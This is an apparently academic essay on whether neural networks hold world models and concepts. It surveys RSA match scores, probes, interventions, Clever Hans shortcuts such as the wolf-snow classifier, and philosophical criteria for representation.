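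The second half of this argument is weaker than the first. In the Kraków example, raters who hadn't heard the news would also prefer "Warsaw". Fine-tuning rewards answers that match raters' beliefs, so it rewards the truth only as far as those beliefs are accurate. Williams could reply that the raters' beliefs are at least about Poland rather than about word frequencies. Training that checks answers against the facts would support his conclusion better than training on raters' opinions.

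Knowing a model's task also doesn't tell us which correspondence the model uses. A model trained only to predict text could use a map of the real world as an intermediate step. To continue an essay by someone who knows little geography, it might start from the correct capitals and then introduce plausible mistakes. Another model might produce the same text from word statistics alone.

Williams proposes an experiment to test whether a layer's vectors represent facts about the world or the statistics of text. Researchers would change the vectors to match the real relation between countries and capitals more closely, then separately change them to match the statistics of text more closely, and see which change helps more. This requires cases where the two differ. For example, writers may well mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, or Nigeria with Lagos more often than with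 Abuja. "Helps" should mean giving higher probability to the words people actually write for a model with pre-training alone, and giving more correct answers for a fine-tuned model.

Chen and colleagues took a first step by shifting city vectors. They also moved the vectors closer to the right coordinates, which helped only a little, and they suggested that the models were already near their best. Williams argues that because both models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, had only pre-training, the researchers should have scored how probable the answers were, not whether they were true. He also objects that they didn't compare the real map with a rival structure drawn from word statistics.

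### A definition of a world model

In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) try to make the question experimentally testable by defining a *world model* as something a layer contains. This definition is looser than the one used earlier for the maze-solving programs, because a world model only has to record the state of the world, not predict the results of actions.

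Their definition compares two routes from the world to a simplified picture of it. For the four cities on the railway, the picture, *M*, is a position along the line. One route goes directly from the world to the picture. Here a surveyor measures where city D is and gets 7. The other goes through the network. Someone writes a text that names city D, the network's early layers turn the text into an activation vector, and a probe reads 6.8 off that vector. The layer contains a world model if both routes give the same result, at least approximately, for every state of the world:

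$$\varphi_1(w)=g(f_1(\alpha(w)))$$

Here *w* is a state of the world, α produces the network's input from it, $f_1$ is the part of the network up to the chosen layer, *g* is the probe and $\varphi_1$ is the direct measurement. Both *g* and $\varphi_1$ must be simple. Otherwise any layer would pass, because we could choose any *g* and define $\varphi_1$ as the result.

Because the definition relies on a probe, a layer can contain a world model even if its distances match the world badly, as in the layer with the extra unit for capitals. The definition also concerns a network's internals rather than its performance, so a program that plays perfect tic-tac-toe by looking up every sequence of moves in a table doesn't have a world model in this sense.

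Li and colleagues add three further conditions to rule out trivial cases:

| Condition | What it requires | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | No comparably simple function can read *M* directly from the input | A network that merely passes on a map already present in its data |
| Emergent | No comparably simple function can read *M* from the output | A network whose task was to output the map |
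| Causal | *M* predicts at least some varying aspect of the output | A map in a part of the layer that later layers ignore |

They explain the "learned" condition with word counts, which already contain rough information about geography. A network that received such counts as input could have a map without having learned one, so they say Gurnee and Tegmark's results don't yet establish a learned world model. Barenholtz's comparison with fixed word vectors comes close to the missing check, and the vectors left only some of the ordering of places within countries unexplained.

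For the "causal" condition, they write $f_2$ for the rest of the network after the chosen layer, and *h* for a function that picks out some aspect of the output. There must then be a function $\varphi_2$ for which

$$h(f_2(z))=\varphi_2(g(z)),$$

where *z* is the activation vector. In other words, knowing the world model is enough to predict that aspect of the output. If it is enough to predict the whole output, the world model is *causally complete*, which they expect only in small artificial tasks.

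Their main example comes from a 2017 study by Alec Radford and colleagues, who trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its units tracked whether a review was positive or negative, although nobody had trained the network to detect this. The network wrote positive reviews when the researchers fixed the unit at 1 and negative ones when they fixed it at 0. The unit controls one aspect of the text, but it isn't complete, because it doesn't determine the next character.

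The causal condition addresses Williams's question about sensitivity, but none of the conditions requires that the network succeed because its states match the world. Suppose a layer's picture of the railway matches the survey and the statistics of newspaper articles equally well. The layer could meet all three conditions, and we still wouldn't know which match explained its answers.

Li and colleagues also accept that real networks will satisfy their equations only approximately. A network that learned to play the board game Othello had an internal record of the board, but later studies found that it also relied on unreliable shortcuts. Li and colleagues therefore treat an approximate world model as a partial explanation of what a network does. In a general-purpose model, they expect to find only *local* world models, which work for only some kinds of input.

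### Rotating the mapping

Similarity scores and interventions can lead to quite different conclusions about the same proposed mapping. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows this with pairs of Pythia language models of different sizes. The researchers fitted a linear map that predicts one model's activation vectors from the other's. They also made several false maps, including one that applied a random rotation after the fitted map. They scored each map by the share of variance it explained on held-out text, the CKA between the two models, and an intervention test.

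In the intervention test, they added a small change to the first model's activation at one position in a text, used the map to translate that change, and added the translation to the second model at the same position. A correct map should shift both models' predictions for the next token in the same way, so they correlated the shifts. The table gives the median over four pairs of models:

| Map | Variance explained (R²) | CKA | Correlation of the shifts |
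|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted map | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Same map, randomly rotated | −0.96 | 0.61 | −0.01 |
| Map fitted on separate text | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.01 |

The rotated map's predictions are worse than guessing the average, but the CKA doesn't change. CKA compares the two sets of vectors without using the map, so it can't be used to distinguish a good map from a bad one. When the researchers accepted any map with an R² or CKA above 0.5, they accepted 12 of 20 false maps. The intervention test rejected all 20 and accepted the fitted map in all four pairs. Results were similar for protein models, which read sequences of amino acids instead of words.

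R² alone would have rejected the rotated map and all but two of the 20 false ones. The map fitted on separate text is a better argument for using interventions, because it predicted activity fairly well but transferred almost none of the effects.

These maps connect two models, so the same test can't be used to compare a model with a map of France, which has no next-token predictions. Researchers could run a similar test by moving Lyon's vector to where the proposed map would put Lille and checking whether the model's answers about distances change accordingly. If the answers don't change, or change at random, the RSA score is still accurate, but the model isn't using the layer in the way the proposed map implies.

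### Has anyone observed a structural representation?

Researchers disagree about whether anyone has observed representations in the brain. Piccinini and Thompson (2018), in *Neural Representations Observed*, argue that neuroscientists routinely observe and manipulate them in the laboratory, and that representations are therefore as real as neurons. Facchin argues that nobody has observed a neural state that meets Gładziejewski's conditions.

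He starts with single neurons. A neuron's response to a tilted bar would need parts that correspond to parts of the bar, but neuroscientists have found no natural way to divide the response. They usually treat the neuron as a detector and don't claim, for instance, that its first spike stands for the left end of the bar.

Groups of neurons look more promising, because some areas of the brain are laid out like maps. Neighbouring neurons in the touch area of the cortex serve neighbouring parts of the body. But if we moved these neurons around and kept all their connections, they would presumably work as before, so the layout itself doesn't guide action. Facchin supports this with an experiment by Hartmann and colleagues, who fitted rats with infrared sensors and connected the sensors to the touch area. In some rats the connections followed the layout, with the front sensor connected to the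 head region, and in others they ignored it. All the rats learned to tell the lights apart well. Those whose connections followed the layout learned faster, but Facchin doubts that this counts as exploitation, since the layout made no difference once the rats had learned. The experiment also changed which sensors fed which neurons, so it didn't test the layout alone.

His argument about cortical layout doesn't carry over directly to correspondence tests. A unit's position in the activation vector would be the equivalent of a neuron's position in the brain, and reordering the units leaves RSA scores unchanged. The distance between two activation vectors, however, usually has some effect on later processing. Later layers compute weighted sums, so two vectors that are close together must produce similar results unless the weights are very large, though vectors that are far apart may also produce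 similar results.

Facchin reaches the same negative verdict about activation spaces, which are the closest thing in the brain to what RSA measures. One of his requirements, based on his reading of Gładziejewski, is that a single state must resemble the target through its parts. This is a particular problem for correspondence tests because the vectors in a model matrix usually come from separate inputs, so the whole map never exists in the network at one time. A language model can partly avoid this problem. If a prompt mentions five cities, the model has a vector for each of them at the same time, and later layers can combine them.

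Part of this disagreement is about what "representation" means. Piccinini and Thompson use the word more broadly than Gładziejewski does, so what neuroscientists observe could count as representations for them but not for him.

### What does the notion add?

Artiga has a different objection. He thinks exploitation can mean several things, and the weaker versions cover too much while the stronger ones owe their appeal to something else.

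He starts with a cricket that avoids bats. A cell in its hearing organ fires quickly when it detects a bat's ultrasound and slowly when it doesn't. The cricket survives because the two rates correspond to the two situations, so on a weak reading the cell is a structural representation. But if we changed the fast rate from 50 to 100 times the slow one and kept it tied to the sound, the cricket would escape just as often. It relies on each rate corresponding to the right situation, not on the relation between the rates. The same holds for a system that works like a list, with one internal state for each situation and one response for each state. We could change the relations among the states in any way without affecting the responses.

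A language model could store facts about cities this way. Each city's vector might lead to the right country, language and climate without the model using the distances between vectors. The network that names animals is a small example of this.

A stricter definition requires the system to use the relation itself, but bees easily meet it. A bee that links yellow with nectar has a connection between two internal states that corresponds to a real connection between yellow flowers and food. This correspondence clearly matters to the bee's success, since a link between pink and nectar learned from painted flowers would stop working once the paint wore off. But the link may be no more than two connected detectors.

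Artiga adds further requirements. One, from Shea, is that some part of the system must respond to the relation between the states. The brain may do this when it works out which features belong to the same object. On one hypothesis, the cells for "yellow" and "round" fire in synchrony when a single object has both properties, and other cells respond to that timing. One could also require a system to perform several operations on its states, or to use them *offline*, with no current input from the target. Place cells plausibly meet all these requirements.

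He argues that offline use may then be what makes place cells such a convincing case. Any system that can work with absent things seems to need representations, whether or not it does so by structural correspondence. The extra features also don't reliably occur together. For example, the body's daily clock is a kind of detector, yet it can keep time for days without outside light. He concludes that structural representations may not be a single natural kind.

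This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a general theory of what makes something a representation. Researchers running a correspondence test can mostly avoid it. They need only test whether Llama-2's later layers respond to the distances between vectors and whether that response helps the model, which they can do without deciding whether Llama-2 has a paradigmatic representation.

### RSA as evidence of correspondence

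Mamak and Miłkowski (2025), in *Meaning from matching*, defend RSA against much of this scepticism while accepting that it is incomplete. They say it measures two partial correspondences, one between objects and the activity they cause, and one between the arrangement of that activity and another arrangement. Their main evidence is that similar categories keep appearing in brain data. Humans and macaques both separate living from lifeless things in a high-level visual area, with finer groups such as faces and limbs within those categories. Mamak and Miłkowski argue that an arbitrary code wouldn't do this. In a computer, for example, similar contents needn't have similar memory addresses. They compare their reasoning to the "no miracles" argument for scientific realism, which holds that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories weren't roughly true.

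This shows that the code isn't arbitrary, but that requirement is fairly easy to meet. Even a network with random weights tends to give similar pictures similar vectors, because small changes in the inputs change weighted sums only a little. So a system could cluster similar things without using the clusters. Mamak and Miłkowski mention that efficiency could explain why there are clusters, though they think it can't explain why the clusters follow categories that are meaningful to us. The experiments by Dujmović and colleagues suggest that hierarchical confounds could sometimes explain this.

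They have a stronger reply to the philosopher Kohár, who argues that the structure of an internal state is enough to explain a system's success, so its resemblance to the world adds nothing. They answer that resemblance is a relation between two things, so facts about one of them can't settle whether it holds. In Williams's example, if Poland moved its capital to Kraków, nothing inside the model would change, but its answer to a question about the capital would become false.

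Their requirements differ from Gładziejewski's only in that a representation need not be able to work apart from its target, since perception can represent things while the senses are still in contact with them. They still require error detection, so a system represents something only if it can check one source of information against another and respond when they disagree. On this view, a frog that snaps at dummies and never registers the difference from real insects may not be representing insects.

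RSA can't show whether a system does any of this, so Mamak and Miłkowski recommend treating a good RSA result as a reason to look for the parts of the system that evaluate the information and detect errors. In a language model, researchers could look for layers that respond differently when a prompt puts Marseille north of Lille, then check whether that difference disappears after they disturb the arrangement of the city vectors.

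## Does a match show that the model has learned a concept?

A network could sort animals accurately by the distances between its vectors without having the concept of a wolf. The distances might instead reflect something else in the photographs that usually appears with wolves. To tell whether the network has the concept, we need to know what having a concept involves.

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, starts from two things that people who have a concept can do. He doesn't define concepts, because philosophers rarely agree on what they are. First, people can sort instances from non-instances, which he calls the concept's *abstractional role*. Someone with the concept of a metro can usually tell that London and Munich each have one. Second, people can use the concept to perform tasks, which he calls its *functional role*. A child has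 learned addition if she can solve moderately difficult sums she has never seen before. Learning a concept comes in degrees, so a child may add positive numbers correctly but fail with negative ones.

Freiesleben proposes two conditions for a part *U* of a trained model to represent a concept *C*:

1. *Coactivation.* *U* is active when the model receives instances of *C*.
2. *Functional role.* Removing or altering *U* removes or alters the role that *C* plays in the model's predictions.

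A match score can be evidence of coactivation, meaning that some pattern of activity goes with a concept. For example, a layer might give all wolves similar vectors that are far from its vectors for huskies. The score doesn't show whether the model uses that pattern (exploitation) or what the pattern does in the model's computation (functional role). *What Machine Learning Tells Us About the Mathematical Structure of Concepts* (Otsuka, 2024) sorts theories of concepts into four approaches, based on abstraction, similarity, function and invariance, and RSA measures only similarity.

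Some units in real networks do seem to be active when a concept is present without having much of a functional role. David Bau and colleagues looked for units in image networks that respond to particular things, such as airplanes. They compared the part of each picture where a unit was most active with the part that people had labelled, and divided the overlap by the total area the two covered. They counted a unit as matching a concept if the result was above 4%, and even their best examples reached only about 30%. In one network, up to 37 units matched "airplane". In a follow-up study, removing units lowered accuracy on the affected class by about 8% on average, though by 50% in one case. The average drop may be small partly because other units can compensate for a missing one, but a researcher who looked only at when the units were active would have overestimated their importance.

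### Wolves on snow

Freiesleben mentions a case from Ribeiro and colleagues (2016), in which a classifier told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. Suppose we test a simple classifier of this kind on twenty photographs of huskies on grass and twenty of wolves on snow. Its middle layer has a single unit, which outputs 1 if there is snow and 0 if there isn't. The distance between two photographs is then 0 if they show the same species and 1 if they don't. A reference matrix built from the species labels contains the same numbers.

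The match score is perfect and the classifier labels every photograph correctly, but it would also label an empty snowfield a wolf, so the match does not show that it has learned what a wolf is. A permutation test would not reveal this problem. It would correctly rule out chance, because the layer does separate the two groups of pictures.

Researchers call this a *Clever Hans* effect, after a horse in the early 1900s who seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to his owner's unintentional cues. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) uses the story to warn against crediting AI systems with abilities before ruling out simpler explanations. Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Ontological Commitment in Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, show how the effect could shape a whole hierarchy. A model that groups frogs, cats, dogs and horses by biology separates frogs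 from the three mammals, but one that groups them by the usual background of their pictures can produce a different tree.

### Crossing the animal with the background

To find out which property the layer follows, we need photographs in which species and background vary separately, for example ten huskies on grass, ten huskies on snow, ten wolves on grass and ten wolves on snow. We then make two reference matrices for these forty photographs, one from the species labels and one from the backgrounds.

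These two matrices are identical for the ordinary photographs, so any score will be the same for both. For the crossed photographs, their correlation is −0.03. The table shows Pearson's correlation for four imaginary layers, each with a separate unit for every property it responds to.

| What the layer responds to | Ordinary photographs, either matrix | Crossed photographs, species matrix | Crossed photographs, background matrix |
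|---|---|---|---|
| Species only | 1 | 1 | −0.03 |
| Snow only | 1 | −0.03 | 1 |
| Both, equally strongly | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Both, snow three times as strongly | 1 | 0.19 | 0.96 |

The last layer looks almost like a pure snow detector, but the network could still use that layer's other unit to identify the species, so we also need to check the network's answers. The classifier that responds only to snow gets exactly half the crossed photographs right, because it mislabels every husky on snow and every wolf on grass.

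Vision researchers have used stimulus sets built on the same principle. *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity* describes one by Bracci and Op de Beeck with six categories, such as animals, minerals and tools, and nine objects in each. Every object has a counterpart of matching shape in another category. Sixteen people arranged the pictures on a screen by shape and by category, which gave one matrix for shape and one for category. *The representational hierarchy in human and artificial visual systems* paired six animals with the scenes they usually appear in, such as clownfish with anemones, but showed the animals against neutral backgrounds so that the animal couldn't be identified from its background.

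Crossing separates only the properties the researcher thought of. If most of the huskies in our forty pictures wear collars and none of the wolves do, a collar detector will still score well against the species matrix.

The same difficulty affects methods that intervene on the network. Freiesleben describes TCAV, which finds the direction in a layer that separates pictures showing a concept from pictures that don't, and then tests whether moving the layer's activations along that direction changes the network's predictions. Researchers have used it to show that an image network relied on colours such as red to recognise fire engines. But if basketballs are the only orange things in the example pictures, the direction for "basketball" may really be a direction for "orange".

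### What forty photographs leave open

Even if the layer passes the crossed test, with a single unit near 0 for huskies and near 1 for wolves whatever the background, the match score doesn't determine which cutoff the network uses to separate them. A later layer could classify anything above 0.1 as a wolf, or only anything above 0.9, and both rules would sort all forty pictures correctly. A half-husky, half-wolf animal might produce 0.5, which the first rule would classify as a wolf and the second as a husky.

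The score also doesn't cover cases unlike those in the sample, such as puppies, drawings or animals in fog. In a famous example, an image network recognised a panda but called it a gibbon after researchers added noise that people can't see. Boge (discussed below) cites work in which networks trained to withstand one kind of alteration still failed on others, including simulated snow and fog. Heavier simulated snow hid more of the object but wasn't generally more likely to cause errors, so the networks apparently weren't having the same trouble a person would.

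The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Concepts* explains that, according to some theories, people judge whether a thing belongs to a category by how close it is to examples they remember. RSA can detect this kind of structure. But people also use knowledge of causes. They know that flu involves a virus and a runny nose, and that the virus causes the runny nose. A matrix of distances could place the two close together without recording which causes the other. Concepts also combine, and a good match for pictures of wolves and pictures of sleeping animals would not show that the network could handle "sleeping wolf".

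A misapplied concept is even harder to detect. If a network's vector for a husky on snow lies among its vectors for wolves, its similarity score against the species matrix falls a little. The drop would be the same whether the network had mistaken the husky for a wolf or had correctly registered the snow.

### Proxies for concepts

In *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, Boge (2024) defines a *functional concept proxy* as a part of a network that plays the same causal roles as a concept would within a given set of tasks, but fails to play them in some task outside that set. The snow unit is a proxy for the concept of a wolf when the task is to label ordinary photographs, but it fails when a photograph shows a husky on snow.

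Boge uses a modest notion of a concept, so that networks don't fail by definition. It comes partly from the philosophers Albert Newen and Andreas Bartels, who wanted to explain how a parrot named Alex could answer questions about whether two objects had the same colour or shape, even when the objects were new to him. They argued that having one concept requires a *minimal semantic net*. To have the concept of yellow, Alex would need a contrasting colour and at least two contrasting shapes, which he could combine with the colours but not with each other. Boge adds that a concept must be open to enrichment. For example, a student who at first knows only that "epigenetics" sounds like "genetics" will gradually connect it with many other concepts.

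Boge's main example is a network that generates pictures. Bau and colleagues found units that were active where the network drew trees, and fewer trees appeared as they set more of these units to zero. These units therefore seem to meet both of Freiesleben's conditions. But the same network had units that produced meaningless greyish-violet smudges. A person learning about bedrooms would probably never connect beds with smudges, and Boge concludes that the network had learned which pixels go together and not what a bed is.

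This seems too quick. Someone who had seen bedrooms only in stained photographs might also draw the stains, and we wouldn't deny that they knew what a bed was. Boge's broader point is more convincing because it depends on tasks rather than a single kind of mistake. If the tree units stopped working as soon as the network had to do something else with trees, such as count them, "proxy" would be the better description. Boge also considers the suggestion that networks have concepts alien to us, and finds it contrived when a tiny change to a picture is enough to make them fail. He compares such a network to a police officer who fails to recognise a fugitive wearing a little make-up.

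He expected it to become easier to attribute actual concepts to models once they worked with several kinds of input. Such models are now common, so his doubts about image generators don't automatically apply to them.

### Information, use and misrepresentation

A correspondence test leaves researchers needing a way to check the rest, and Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes one. She gives three criteria for a layer's activations to represent a property of the input, such as whether a word is a noun:

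1. *Information.* The activations carry information about the property.
2. *Use.* The system uses this information to perform its task.
3. *Misrepresentation.* It must be possible, at least in principle, for the activations to be wrong about the property.

She presents them as building blocks that many theories of representation share, and not as a complete definition.

Researchers can check for information with a probe. If *Z* is the property and *h* the activation vector, the information they share is

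$$I(Z;h)=H(Z)-H(Z\mid h),$$

where $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the property beforehand and $H(Z\mid h)$ is the uncertainty that remains once we know the vector. A probe's average error, measured as cross-entropy, can't be lower than the remaining uncertainty, so a probe with a small error guarantees a certain amount of information. With equal numbers of huskies and wolves, the initial uncertainty is one bit. The snow unit therefore carries one full bit about the species in the ordinary photographs and none in the crossed ones.

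A match score is evidence that a model's internal states share information with the world. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) points out that a state can share a great deal of information with something without representing it. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age even if no mind or other system interprets them.

To test whether the model uses the information, Harding proposes removing it and checking whether performance suffers. Nobody knows exactly how later layers read the vector, so the change should reduce the information available to every plausible probe. It should also leave information about other properties intact. Performance must also suffer in the expected way. Suppose a language model continues "the man with the children" with "is" at 99% and "are" at 1%. Removing the information that the subject is singular should bring the two close to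 50% each. If the model switches to "was" instead, the researchers have changed something other than number.

Harding illustrates the test for misrepresentation with a hypothetical case in which the language model BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and someone blames this on BERT taking "waltzes" for a verb. Researchers would change BERT's vector for "waltzes" until probes classify the word as a noun, leaving everything else as it was. If BERT then becomes more likely to accept the sentence, the original vector had misrepresented the word.

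Harding's requirement to leave other properties alone matters for the wolf classifier, which labels a husky on snow "wolf". Changing the snow unit from 1 to 0 corrects the label to "husky" but also erases correct information about the snow. With only one unit, we can't correct the label without erasing that information, so the test doesn't show that the unit misrepresents the husky. The unit is better described as representing the snow correctly, while the rest of the network wrongly uses the snow to classify the husky as a wolf.

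Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, restate the criterion so that researchers can test it without waiting for the model to fail on its own. Researchers copy activations that carry information about a property into the processing of another input and see whether the model mistakes that input for one with the property. Without Harding's control for other properties, however, the snow unit would pass as a unit for species, because copying its value from a wolf picture into a husky picture makes the classifier answer "wolf".

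*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the third criterion. It argues that representation and misrepresentation don't explain anything by themselves, so a test for representation can leave misrepresentation out. It also objects that Harding makes claims about representation less general by tying them to a particular task. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) finds the criterion more useful. In its example, part of a small network wrongly treats two inputs as the same, and the paper suggests that this misrepresentation helps to explain the network's wrong answer. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, since a state can help to explain an error without explaining it alone. The criterion seems worth keeping for a correspondence test, because a layer that could never misrepresent wolves would be hard to distinguish from one that merely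 responds to whatever is in the picture.

### The argument from success

One could skip these tests and argue from performance alone that a network's internal structure must match the real kinds in the world, because otherwise its success at prediction would be a miracle. Mamak and Miłkowski borrowed this reasoning from the philosophy of science to defend RSA. Freiesleben finds a version of it behind much of machine learning. In this version, networks now do things that once only people could do, and people do them by using concepts, so networks must have developed the same concepts.

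He accepts that networks predict well. Theorists can't yet guarantee this, but networks have a strong record on images, text, speech and medical data. Their success depends on new data resembling the training data. For example, a classifier that relies on snow to recognize wolves can mislabel a husky photographed in winter.

There is also good evidence for the next premise, that such success requires a network to pick up real regularities. Engineers routinely adapt a network trained on one task to another with little new data, which would fail if the network had learned only accidents of the first dataset. Boge describes more direct evidence from physics. Chang and colleagues trained a network to detect a hypothetical particle in simulated collisions, then reweighted the data so that the particle's mass no longer distinguished the relevant events. In one of the two physical models, the network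 then did no better than guessing. In the other, this happened only after they also removed information about the angles at which particles flew off. Iten and colleagues trained a network called SciNet to predict the motion of a pendulum. The network had to compress its data into three units. Two of them came to track the damping and the stiffness in the physicists' equation, while the third was barely active.

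The argument fails because the real regularities a network learns need not match the categories people use. To tell sweaters from shoes, a network could use their shape, which defines them, or shoelaces, which people also notice. It could also use the fine texture of knitted fabric, a reliable cue that people seldom use, or a colour that happens to be common in one dataset. Work by Ilyas and colleagues suggests that networks learn many features like this texture, which predict well on new photographs although people don't use them. Freiesleben suspects that there are more useful features of this kind than ones people use, and concludes that networks probably learn a mixture of human and non-human concepts.

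A network's success is weaker evidence that its structure matches our kinds if networks can also predict well using non-human features. Suppose that a network whose structure matches has a 90% chance of predicting well, and that one whose structure doesn't match has a 10% chance. If a quarter of all networks match, then 75% of the successful ones do. If non-human features raise the non-matching networks' chance to 50%, the figure falls to 37.5%. The figure also depends on the proportion of all networks that match, which we can't learn from the success of a single network. If only one network in twenty matches, then 32% of the successful ones do, even with the original 10% chance.

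*Explaining AI's successes* (2026) defends a weaker form of the argument, in which predictive success supports the existence of *quasi-representations*, which would be representations if they were also about something. Its example is GraphCast, an AI system that forecasts the weather. The philosophers who wrote the paper had earlier argued for full representations but now find the weaker conclusion more plausible. The weaker conclusion also fits the evidence from physics better, since SciNet's two units track the right quantities whether or not they are about a pendulum.

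Boge worries about networks that succeed by using features nobody has a concept for. He calls this the *Actually Smart Hans* problem because, unlike the horse Clever Hans, the network really has learned something, but people can't tell what. Such a network could score badly against every reference matrix people know how to build and still have found real structure.
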